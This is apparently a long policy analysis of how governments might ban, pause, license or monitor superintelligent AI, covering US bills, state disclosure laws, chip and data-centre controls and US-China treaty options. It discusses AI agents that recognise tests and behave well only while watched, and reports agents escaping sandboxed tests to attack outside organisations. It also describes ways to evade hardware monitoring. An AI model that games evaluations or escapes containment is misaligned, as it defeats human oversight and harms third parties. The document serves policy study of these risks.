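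A regulator's test for this behaviour is unsafe if it gives the agent a real opportunity to escape human control, because a dangerous agent may take it. If the test gives no such opportunity, a sufficiently capable agent may realise this and behave well, so passing reveals little. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

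Some arithmetic shows how little a passed test could be worth. Imagine that a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is dangerous. A safe agent passes the test 99% of the time. If a dangerous agent would pass only half the time, then a pass lowers the chance that this one is dangerous to about 5%:

(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.053

But if a dangerous agent recognises the test and passes 98% of the time, the same calculation gives 9.9%. The regulator has learned almost nothing, and repeating the test would help little because the agent would recognise it again.

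The Hugging Face breach provides some support for Cohen and colleagues, although nobody claims that the agents involved planned far better than people. OpenAI's test was clearly unsafe, but it was also very informative, which suggests that developers can learn a good deal from systems that are capable enough to misbehave but not to hide it. The argument depends on whether those lessons carry over to a much more capable successor.

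Another reply is that researchers might find ways to inspect a model's internal workings instead of relying on its behaviour. Yet another is that today's language models first learn to predict text, which may make them less single-minded than an agent that has only ever pursued a reward. Neither is reassuring enough yet to justify building the most capable agents, because developers cannot reliably read a model's intentions and increasingly train language models with rewards. But both are reasons to let a ban lapse if the science improves. A statute could end the ban for a class of systems when an independent scientific body finds that the class can be tested safely and informatively.

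Cohen and colleagues' proposal would also cover fewer systems than a ban on everything that outperforms people. It would not cover a machine that proved theorems better than any mathematician but pursued no goal beyond the next proof, because that machine would not be a long-term planning agent. This narrower scope is an advantage for anyone who wants medical and scientific benefits, as Casar says he does.

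### Objections to a ban

One objection to the Sanders-Casar bill is that its definition may cover existing systems or none at all. Musk and LeCun already disagree about whether superintelligence has arrived, and with 20 years in prison at stake, a company needs to know which view a court would accept. American courts can strike down a criminal law as too vague if an ordinary person can't tell what it prohibits.

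Supporters could reply that the department would rarely need to rely on the definition. Because the pause and the later approval process begin at a much lower threshold, the department would see a model long before anyone had to decide whether it was superintelligent. It could also publish a list of tests and tell developers in advance which results would classify a model as superintelligent. This reply is persuasive for models trained with a lot of compute, but weaker for a small model that learns from a large one, because the small model might become superintelligent without the department ever seeing it.

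The other main objection is that a ban in one country would only move the work to another. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that a central argument against sweeping restrictions is that China could continue while the United States slows down. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach" and an enforceable deal between the American and Chinese governments.

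Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev despite their differences, and that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping could do the same. His bill would make international agreements an aim of American policy and use export controls to slow development elsewhere. The comparison has limits, because the bill would have the United States stop first, while Reagan did not give up American missiles before the Soviet Union agreed to anything.

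How much work a ban would move abroad depends on which country acts. If Britain alone banned superintelligence, American companies could carry on much as before. An American ban would affect OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI at once. Rivals elsewhere would lose the chance to learn from new American models, but they would also have time to catch up. An American ban would therefore probably delay superintelligence, but would prevent it only if China cooperated. People who think catastrophe is the most likely result of building it should accept a delay that gives rivals time to catch up, but those who mainly fear that a hostile government will build it first should not, at least until there is a treaty.

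### A pause and how it ends

A pause requires less agreement among its supporters than a ban, because they can disagree about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence and still agree that nobody should build it this year. The main difficulty with a pause is deciding when to end it.

A pause that ends on a fixed date is predictable, but the date may arrive before anyone has solved the problem that justified the pause. For example, the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed in November would give evaluators time to study each model before it helped to build the next, but it would be too short if they needed a year.

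The Sanders-Casar pause ends when a condition is met, which ties it more closely to safety but gives great power to whoever controls the condition. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause for years by leaving the department half-staffed, while one who liked it could appoint a friendly secretary, issue weak rules and declare the condition met. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He would nominate the first secretary if the bill passed during his term. Congress could reduce both risks by listing the rules that must exist before work resumes and requiring its own vote if they do not exist within, for example, 18 months.

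Chips and training methods would also keep improving during a pause on large training runs. If developers' available compute doubled during a one-year pause, their first run afterwards could be twice as large as any they could have attempted before. A pause is more useful when developers resume in small steps and regulators test the model after each one.

Some companies have said they would pause voluntarily. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if they could not operate their systems safely, and a 2023 commitment by Anthropic to pause the scaling of its models or delay their release. It complains that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. The complaint became less fair, at least to OpenAI, when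 the company stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. But a company that pauses alone bears the full burden and gets little of the safety benefit, because its competitors keep going.

Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* calls for companies to admit outside evaluators and coordinate the pace of development, and for governments to cooperate. Coordination would protect a cautious company from losing customers to a reckless one, but it might be illegal.

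Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and a deal between competitors to limit output is a standard example. Such a deal may be illegal even if its purpose is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that they could not defend the rule by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. If AI companies agreed to release nothing before June and defended the agreement as a safety measure, they would be making a similar argument.

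An agreement on safety standards is easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement on timing. If five developers each promise to run the same tests before release, they can still compete to finish them first. But if the companies want to agree to slow down, they need help from the government. Even if the Justice Department promised not to prosecute, private plaintiffs could still sue them and, if successful, collect three times their losses. Congress could grant a narrow exemption for safety agreements that an official has approved and that the companies publish. It could also impose the pause itself, and then the companies would not need an agreement.

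A legal pause is better than a voluntary one even for companies that want to slow down. It is also better for the public, because competitors who meet privately to discuss when to release products may be tempted to discuss prices.

### The case for and against licences

A licence requires the developer to prove that a model is safe enough, whereas under most laws the government has to prove that it is dangerous. The main argument for licensing is that the developer has the evidence. OpenAI knows how its model behaved in thousands of internal tests. A regulator would learn the results only if the company had a reason to share them, and needing approval to sell the model would give it a very strong one.

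S. 2938, a bill before Congress from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, has some features of a licence. It would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and require developers to supply details of a model's training and architecture. Under the clause reproduced on Congress.wiki, anyone who has not complied would be barred from deploying a model and fined at least $1 million a day for doing so. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket, though the energy secretary could propose a different definition for Congress to approve.

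The clause makes release depend on a developer's cooperation, which is less demanding than requiring a safe result. A developer that handed over everything and got terrible test scores might still be free to sell the model. The fine may also be too small. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it could treat the $1 million minimum as a cost of doing business unless a court went well above it.

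Dean Ball, who with Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large companies instead of individual models, has objected that licences are too broad in scope and concentrate power. A general-purpose model has no single use for an agency to approve. A medicines regulator can ask whether a pill treats high blood pressure, but a regulator of general-purpose AI would have to consider a model's effect on coding, schoolwork, biology, elections and anything else people might use it for, and could find a reason to refuse almost any model.

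An agency that can refuse a licence for almost any reason could also use that power to favour companies whose owners support the president, or to demand that a model avoid certain political opinions. Established companies may welcome licensing, since a firm with 300 lawyers can get through an approval process that would exhaust a firm with 30 employees. If a few approved companies eventually control most machine intelligence, the officials who approve them would have influence well beyond product safety.

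These dangers are serious, but if Americans for Responsible Innovation is right that the Trump administration has blocked releases without explanation, developers already face something like a licence, with no written standard and no appeal. A statute could limit what officials may consider to a short list of catastrophic harms, such as help with biological weapons or escape from human control, and require written reasons, a deadline and a quick hearing before a judge. Casar adds that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", which is broadly true of aircraft and medicines, though not of most software.

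Congress could also require AI developers to give notice and wait, then let them proceed if the agency raised no objection. Similarly, an American drug company may begin a clinical trial 30 days after filing its application unless the Food and Drug Administration puts the trial on hold. The AI rule would reduce the harm from an idle or hostile agency, but an overworked agency would let some dangerous models through.

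The choice should depend on how bad that mistake would be. A waiting period seems sensible for most new frontier models, because a company can correct many problems after release. A full licence makes more sense where a model shows signs of an ability that could cause irreversible harm. Limiting licences to those models would also mean that few companies needed one at any one time, which partly answers Ball.

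### What disclosure laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require developers to get permission. In California, a large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and review it every year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments and how much outsiders took part in them.

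Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks of using their models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

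The amended RAISE Act follows the same pattern but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to receive the information and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Disclosure informs the public and can also turn a developer's voluntary promises into enforceable duties. In California, a developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework. Disclosure also lets investors, customers and journalists compare companies and ask why one tests for something that another ignores. The state learns which accidents are common before it writes stricter rules.

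The weakness of SB 53 is that each developer writes its own commitments. A developer that commits to 40 detailed tests has far more ways to violate its framework than one that promises to "consider relevant risks", which is hardly possible to violate. A developer can also disclose an alarming result and release the model anyway, because the law gives no official the power to block a release. A report that arrives within 15 days is of limited use when the model might help a novice make a pathogen.

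Federal rules are weaker still. In June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He has since signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies.

### What the new Congress could pass

Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of November 2026. Sanders and Casar had said that their bill should be a top priority if this happened, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona responded by calling for a pause, federal regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Bills from the old Congress lapse when the new one meets in January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs.

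The House can pass a bill by a simple majority, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Before this election, no party had held that many seats in both chambers since the 1960s, and Democrats would have had to win nearly every Republican Senate seat on the ballot to reach 67. Any override will therefore almost certainly need Republican votes.

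The ban has little chance of attracting Republicans. Its best-known sponsors are progressives, and it would create a cabinet department and imprison executives in an industry that the president regards as the key to beating China. Voters did not clearly ask for it either. About 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres ended in new restrictions, but Landes attributes those votes mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A mandatory pause has similar problems, although another serious accident could change Republican minds quickly.

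Narrower bills already have sponsors in both parties. Common Dreams reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards body publish voluntary guidelines for using agents safely. Trump might well sign that bill, since it would not require companies to do anything. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat (2026), opens with a title on governing frontier AI. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending oversight bills after agents had escaped from test environments.

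Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation programme is probably the strictest proposal with a realistic chance of becoming law. It has a Republican author and leaves the final decision on any new definition to Congress. Its supporters would do well to attach it to the annual defence bill, which members of both parties badly want to pass. At the end of Trump's first term, the House voted 322 to 87 and the Senate 81 to 13 to override his veto of that year's bill.

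A federal disclosure law may be easier to pass, because large developers already have to comply with California's SB 53. But Republicans might ask Democrats for a clause overriding state AI laws in return for their votes. With that clause, a weak federal law could leave the public knowing less than SB 53 already requires companies to reveal.

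## Controlling chips and data centres, at home and by treaty

A government can enforce a ban, a pause or a licensing requirement only if it can find the developers who break the rules. Searching for the software would be very unlikely to work, because a trained model with 400 billion parameters fits on a single hard drive. The chips used to train such a model are easier to find because they fill a building.

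### What a large training run needs

Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, and the Dutch company ASML alone supplies the lithography machines that the leading factories use. With these companies' cooperation, a government could count chips as they leave the factory. The count would stay accurate for longer than a count of models, because chips, unlike models, cannot be copied.

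Nvidia rates the H100, a chip it announced in 2022, at about 10^15 operations per second. Large training runs get perhaps 40% of that, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so in that time one chip does:

0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, therefore needs about 32,000 chips:

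10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000

Each chip draws about 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling bring the total to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so the cluster needs about 45 megawatts (MW), enough to power 37,000 American homes.

An electricity company needs plenty of notice before it can connect a large data centre, and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment. But neither electricity bills nor photographs show whether the chips are training a new model or using an old one to answer customers' questions. With hardware controls, a regulator can work out which buildings to visit, but somebody still has to go inside to check what the chips are doing.

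### Registers and cloud providers

The mildest hardware control is a register, which requires anyone who owns a large cluster of AI chips to tell the government where it is, how many chips it contains and who operates it.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included such a duty for clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. At the H100's rating above, that is about 100,000 chips, about three times as many as a developer would need to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. A developer willing to wait a year would need only about 8,000. The order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but officials could not have relied on the register to find a developer that didn't report, because a cluster too small to be registered could complete such a run. A register should cover any cluster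 that could complete a regulated training run within a year.

Many developers rent their chips, so a register of owners would not reveal who was training what. Cloud providers could fill this gap by checking customers' identities and reporting anyone who buys more than a set amount of chip time. They already measure chip time for billing, so they would not have to read anyone's data. A developer could evade the rule by buying a fifth of the time from each of five providers through five shell companies. Each provider would see an ordinary customer, and only a regulator that combined their reports and knew who owned the companies would notice.

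### Export controls and location checks

Export controls determine who can buy chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is the H200, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. But a Chinese company can also train a model on chips it rents in Malaysia.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule meant to close this route. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company is headquartered in the United States. The exemption is reasonable only if American cloud companies check who rents from them, so the rule depends on good customer reporting.

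Supporters of these controls argue that a rival with fewer chips trains fewer and smaller models. Trump gave the main argument against them on 20 November, saying of China that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves", as quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

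Export controls may slow China down now, but they may also make a later treaty harder to verify. The American government can require Nvidia to build a monitoring feature into every chip it sells to China, but it can't require the same of chips that a Chinese company designs and makes.

A location check is one such feature. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make a chip seem further away than it is, but could not make it seem closer. The check fails if someone extracts the key, and a chip that stops replying might be broken rather than stolen. Even a perfect check shows only where a chip is, not what it is computing, so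 a developer could still train a forbidden model at a permitted location.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were as good as an H100 and one developer had them all, it could do four training runs of 10^26 operations at once, but the chips probably went to many buyers.

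### The data centre moratorium

A moratorium on building is a much blunter measure. Sanders introduced S. 4214, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), on 25 March 2026, six months before his bill to ban superintelligence. The moratorium would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre in the United States.

The bill has two alternative definitions of an AI data centre. One covers any site used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. The other covers sites above 20 MW that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or that cool their equipment with liquid. The second definition is easy for an inspector to apply because it depends on a site's power supply and cooling, not on what its computers are doing.

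The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public. They would also have to ensure that new data centres did not raise anyone's electricity bill, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and that local communities could reject them. Some of the conditions have nothing to do with whether a model is dangerous, so a Congress that was satisfied about safety might still leave the moratorium in place because it could not agree on another condition, such as the one on union jobs.

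The bill would let existing data centres keep running, which limits what it could do about superintelligence. Developers would still have the chips they had on the day it passed, and they could find better ways to use them. If training methods became three times more efficient each year, after two years the same chips could do what nine times as many could do at the start.

The bill gives the energy secretary powers to investigate, including subpoenas and inspections. The quarterly public reports on each data centre would cover its water, noise, wages, cooling chemicals and greenhouse gases, among other things, but the bill does not require them to include the number of AI chips at the site or the size of the largest model trained there. With those two figures, the reports would also serve as a register of AI chips and model training.

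S. 4214 would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to include the rules on wealth, subsidies and union jobs, so the ban would probably apply to most American allies as well as to China.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. Trump, by contrast, wants data centres built in the United States. KJZZ reports that he urged communities to make data centres pay them but not to "shut them off", and announced penalties for companies that try to build them abroad. If the penalties work, more of the world's AI chips will be in the United States, where American inspectors could visit them if Congress required inspections.

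### Britain's shutdown power

In June 2026 Alex Sobel, who later introduced the British bill to ban superintelligence, proposed letting ministers switch off a data centre in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported the idea.

Sobel's proposal was an amendment to a government bill on cyber security, printed in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). A minister could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of a single AI system running in one, after an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network and created a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and practise for emergencies. If a minister acted directly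 against an operator that broke these rules, for instance by closing its premises, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

The drills may be the most valuable part, because a minister with the power to close a data centre but no tested way of doing so could lose hours on the telephone while an attack spread.

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said the power would also help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil. The text does not clearly cover that case, because it applies to systems "used or deployed" by a data centre, defined as those available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A research prototype that only its developer could use, like the one in the Hugging Face breach, would probably fall outside that definition.

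The government did not endorse the amendment. Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. In September the Cabinet Office rejected the idea, saying Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" because people could still develop or misuse the models elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) also quotes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who said a British switch would do little to protect the country from superintelligence built in America.

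That is a good reason not to rely on the switch, but a government should still have one. Stopping an attack that might be running on computers in Slough would help even if the same model remained available in Texas. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by an executive at a software company, makes the more practical objection that a large organisation may run thousands of models and connected services, so shutting everything down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent. It recommends being able to cut off one agent's passwords and network access. Companies should be able to do that, but a minister may need to act when a company can't or won't.

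The government proposed a milder measure of its own on 19 October, an amendment meant to help officials learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, as Telecompaper reports in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. By the end of November MPs had again debated the bill, which now included a clause on agents that the Lords had added. Miller writes in *Cyber security* that this clause lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, and that the minister could not immediately give an example of what it would cover. As things stand, Britain is likely to get a power to investigate AI emergencies after they happen,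 but no new power to stop them.

### Training runs that are harder to find

The estimate of 32,000 chips and 45 MW assumes that training methods stay the same, and they have been improving quickly. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold improvement each year. If that continues, a developer could get the same capability two years later with a ninth of the hardware:

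32,000 ÷ 3² ≈ 3,600 chips

45 MW ÷ 3² = 5 MW

A large hospital might use 5 MW. The estimated number of chips is uncertain because the halving time could plausibly have been between five and 14 months, which gives a range of about 1,200 to 9,800 chips after two years. Newer chips also do more work per watt than an H100, which would further reduce the power needed.

The cluster would fall below the 20 MW line in S. 4214 after about nine months. A developer could get below it immediately by using 14,000 chips and training for 200 days instead of 90. The bill's other definition might still apply, but inspectors would have to know the site existed.

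Efficiency gains also make small errors in a register more serious. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and its register accounts for 99% of them. The missing 10,000 are too few for a 10^26 run in 90 days, but two years later they are enough for nearly three runs of equal capability. Similarly, a shipment of smuggled chips that is too small to matter this year may be large enough in two years.

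A developer can also divide a training run between sites. If it spread the original 32,000 chips over ten buildings, each would draw 4.5 MW, and two years of progress would reduce that to 0.5 MW, which wouldn't stand out on an industrial estate. Dividing a run is difficult because the chips normally exchange data constantly, and links between cities are much slower than cables inside a building. Researchers at Google DeepMind reduced this problem in *DiLoCo* (2023), in which eight groups of chips trained a language model together while communicating 500 times less than usual. The models were small, and the method might make a much larger run somewhat less efficient, but a developer hiding from inspectors would probably accept that.

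A regulator could respond by lowering its threshold from 45 MW to 5 MW, but it would have to inspect many harmless buildings. Past a certain point, employees who report secret projects are likely to be more useful than additional satellites. Hardware controls therefore work best in the first few years after a government adopts them, which governments should use to develop other ways of catching cheats.

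### Why two countries might race when neither wants to

No country can prevent superintelligence by controlling only its own data centres. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race to build it or hold back, and each government scores every outcome, with 4 as the best and the American score listed first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
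| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. It does better by racing either way, and so does China. Both therefore race and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

Now suppose they agree to hold back, and each has a 60% chance of detecting the other's cheating early enough to catch up. If one detects cheating, both race and each scores 1. A country that cheats can expect a score of 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, and the other can expect 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

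| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0.6, 2.2 |
| **US races** | 2.2, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

Cheating on a country that holds back now scores 2.2 instead of 3, so neither country gains by breaking the agreement. But a country whose rival is already racing still does better by racing, which scores 1, than by holding back, which scores 0.6. Verification can therefore keep both countries from racing once they have stopped, but they have to stop at the same time.

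With these scores, cheating is worse than complying when the chance of detection exceeds one in three. If inspectors could find a 45 MW cluster 60% of the time but a 5 MW cluster only 20% of the time, two years of better training methods would raise the expected value of cheating from 2.2 to 3.4. The agreement could then collapse even though both governments still wanted it.

The result also depends on what each government thinks it would gain by winning. If a government scores winning alone at 10, because it expects superintelligence to give it permanent military dominance, the chance of detection has to exceed 78% for it to hold back. If it expects to lose control of the superintelligence it builds, it might score winning below 3, and then it would hold back as long as the other side did, even without inspectors. Persuading governments that superintelligence is dangerous to its owner could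 help a treaty as much as better satellites would.

### Three ways to stop a race

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

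In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published the same year, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on deterrence rather than a treaty. They argue that countries will sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world with AI, and that knowing this should deter everyone from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

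| | OpenAI, 2023 | MIRI, 2025 | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Projects above a threshold of capability or resources come under the agency | Countries declare and centralise all clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s | None required, though countries should make clear what would provoke them |
| Inspection | The agency inspects systems, requires audits and tests safety | Inspectors monitor declared sites and can demand access to suspicious ones | Optional, to prevent misunderstandings |
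| Detecting cheating | Tracking of compute and energy use | Tracking of chips from the factory, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers | Espionage |
| Response | Limits on deployment and required levels of security, with no plan for a country that refuses | Escalating measures, up to sabotage or force | Sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres |

OpenAI's proposal would be the easiest for governments to accept, partly because it leaves the hard questions open. The IAEA is also an imperfect model for an AI agency. It treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. Better engineering can cut the computing power needed for a given AI capability ninefold in two years, but it has not cut the uranium needed for a bomb that fast. An AI agency would therefore need the power to lower its thresholds regularly without every member ratifying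 a new treaty.

MIRI's draft is the most complete of the three. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American state threshold, and monitor those above 10^22. The limit of 16 chips would keep an undeclared cluster from breaking the rule quickly, since 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient, to stop better methods from shortening those five years.

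The restriction on research follows from the treaty's low limits on chips and compute, but democracies would find it the hardest part to accept. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, which many university departments could own, and inspectors would have to judge whether a mathematician's idea was dangerous. The treaty would also ban training another model like Llama 3 405B, which used about 38 times the permitted compute. People who share MIRI's view of the danger will consider these restrictions minor by comparison. For anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, a treaty limited to much larger training runs would make more sense.

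The deterrence scheme has the advantage of not requiring a treaty. Several countries can already spy on data centres and attack them through their networks. But nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, whereas progress towards superintelligence is gradual and mostly invisible. A government could strike too late because it missed a 5 MW cluster, or start a war over a data centre that was only running a shopping assistant. Sabotage may also achieve little if the developer has a copy of the model elsewhere.

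Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, seems at least as worried about the danger as he was then. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in an essay of 22 November 2026 he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people.

Even governments that prefer deterrence to a treaty should want declarations. A country that knows where its rival's large clusters are, and roughly what they are doing, is less likely to attack the wrong building. Declarations would also be a natural first step for two governments that don't yet trust each other enough to admit inspectors.

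### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials first met for formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The two governments held their first AI dialogue of Trump's current term in September 2026 (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, they announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The next exchange was due by November.

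A channel for reporting incidents could prevent a serious misunderstanding. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were American, and so was their victim. If they had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might reasonably have suspected the American government. A quick message explaining that a company had lost control of a test might prevent retaliation.

Bessent described more ambitious plans on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

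Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

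Back in Washington the next day, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ reports that he did not say what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them. In Shenzhen he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, so the guardrails may be modest.

The most specific result concerns weapons. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. According to TechRadar, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and the two still have to decide which actions count as major.

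By the end of November, the dialogue had produced a promise of an alert channel and an unwritten understanding about weapons. Neither country had publicly agreed to declare a data centre, admit an inspector or limit a training run. In terms of the two-country game, they have started to discuss restraint but have done nothing to make cheating more likely to be caught.

A useful next step would be for the two countries to exchange lists of all their AI data centres above 20 MW. Each could check much of the other's list against satellite photographs, and neither would reveal much that the other's spies could not already find. The lists would not expose a hidden 5 MW cluster, but catching a government leaving out a large site would give early warning that it might not comply with a stricter agreement.

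The chip dispute could make an agreement harder to reach. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, and China's trade truce with the United States lasts only until 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the presidents were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

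Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to put AI safety at the top of the agenda. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* lists his aims, which include prompt reports of incidents and independent checks on how developers manage risks. None of them covers chips or data centres. Without some control over hardware, independent experts could check developers that let them in but would have no way of finding one that kept its existence secret.

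## Supervising training and use inside the company

Once a regulator has found a large training run, it has to decide how closely to supervise the developer before anyone outside the company can use the model. Laws that apply only from a model's release leave supervision before then to the developer. In 2026, models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests.

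### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI measures how well its models can attack computer systems by giving agents a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. OpenAI switches off some safeguards for these tests to measure what a model can do without them. Good measurement requires this, but it leaves the sandbox as the main protection for people outside the test.

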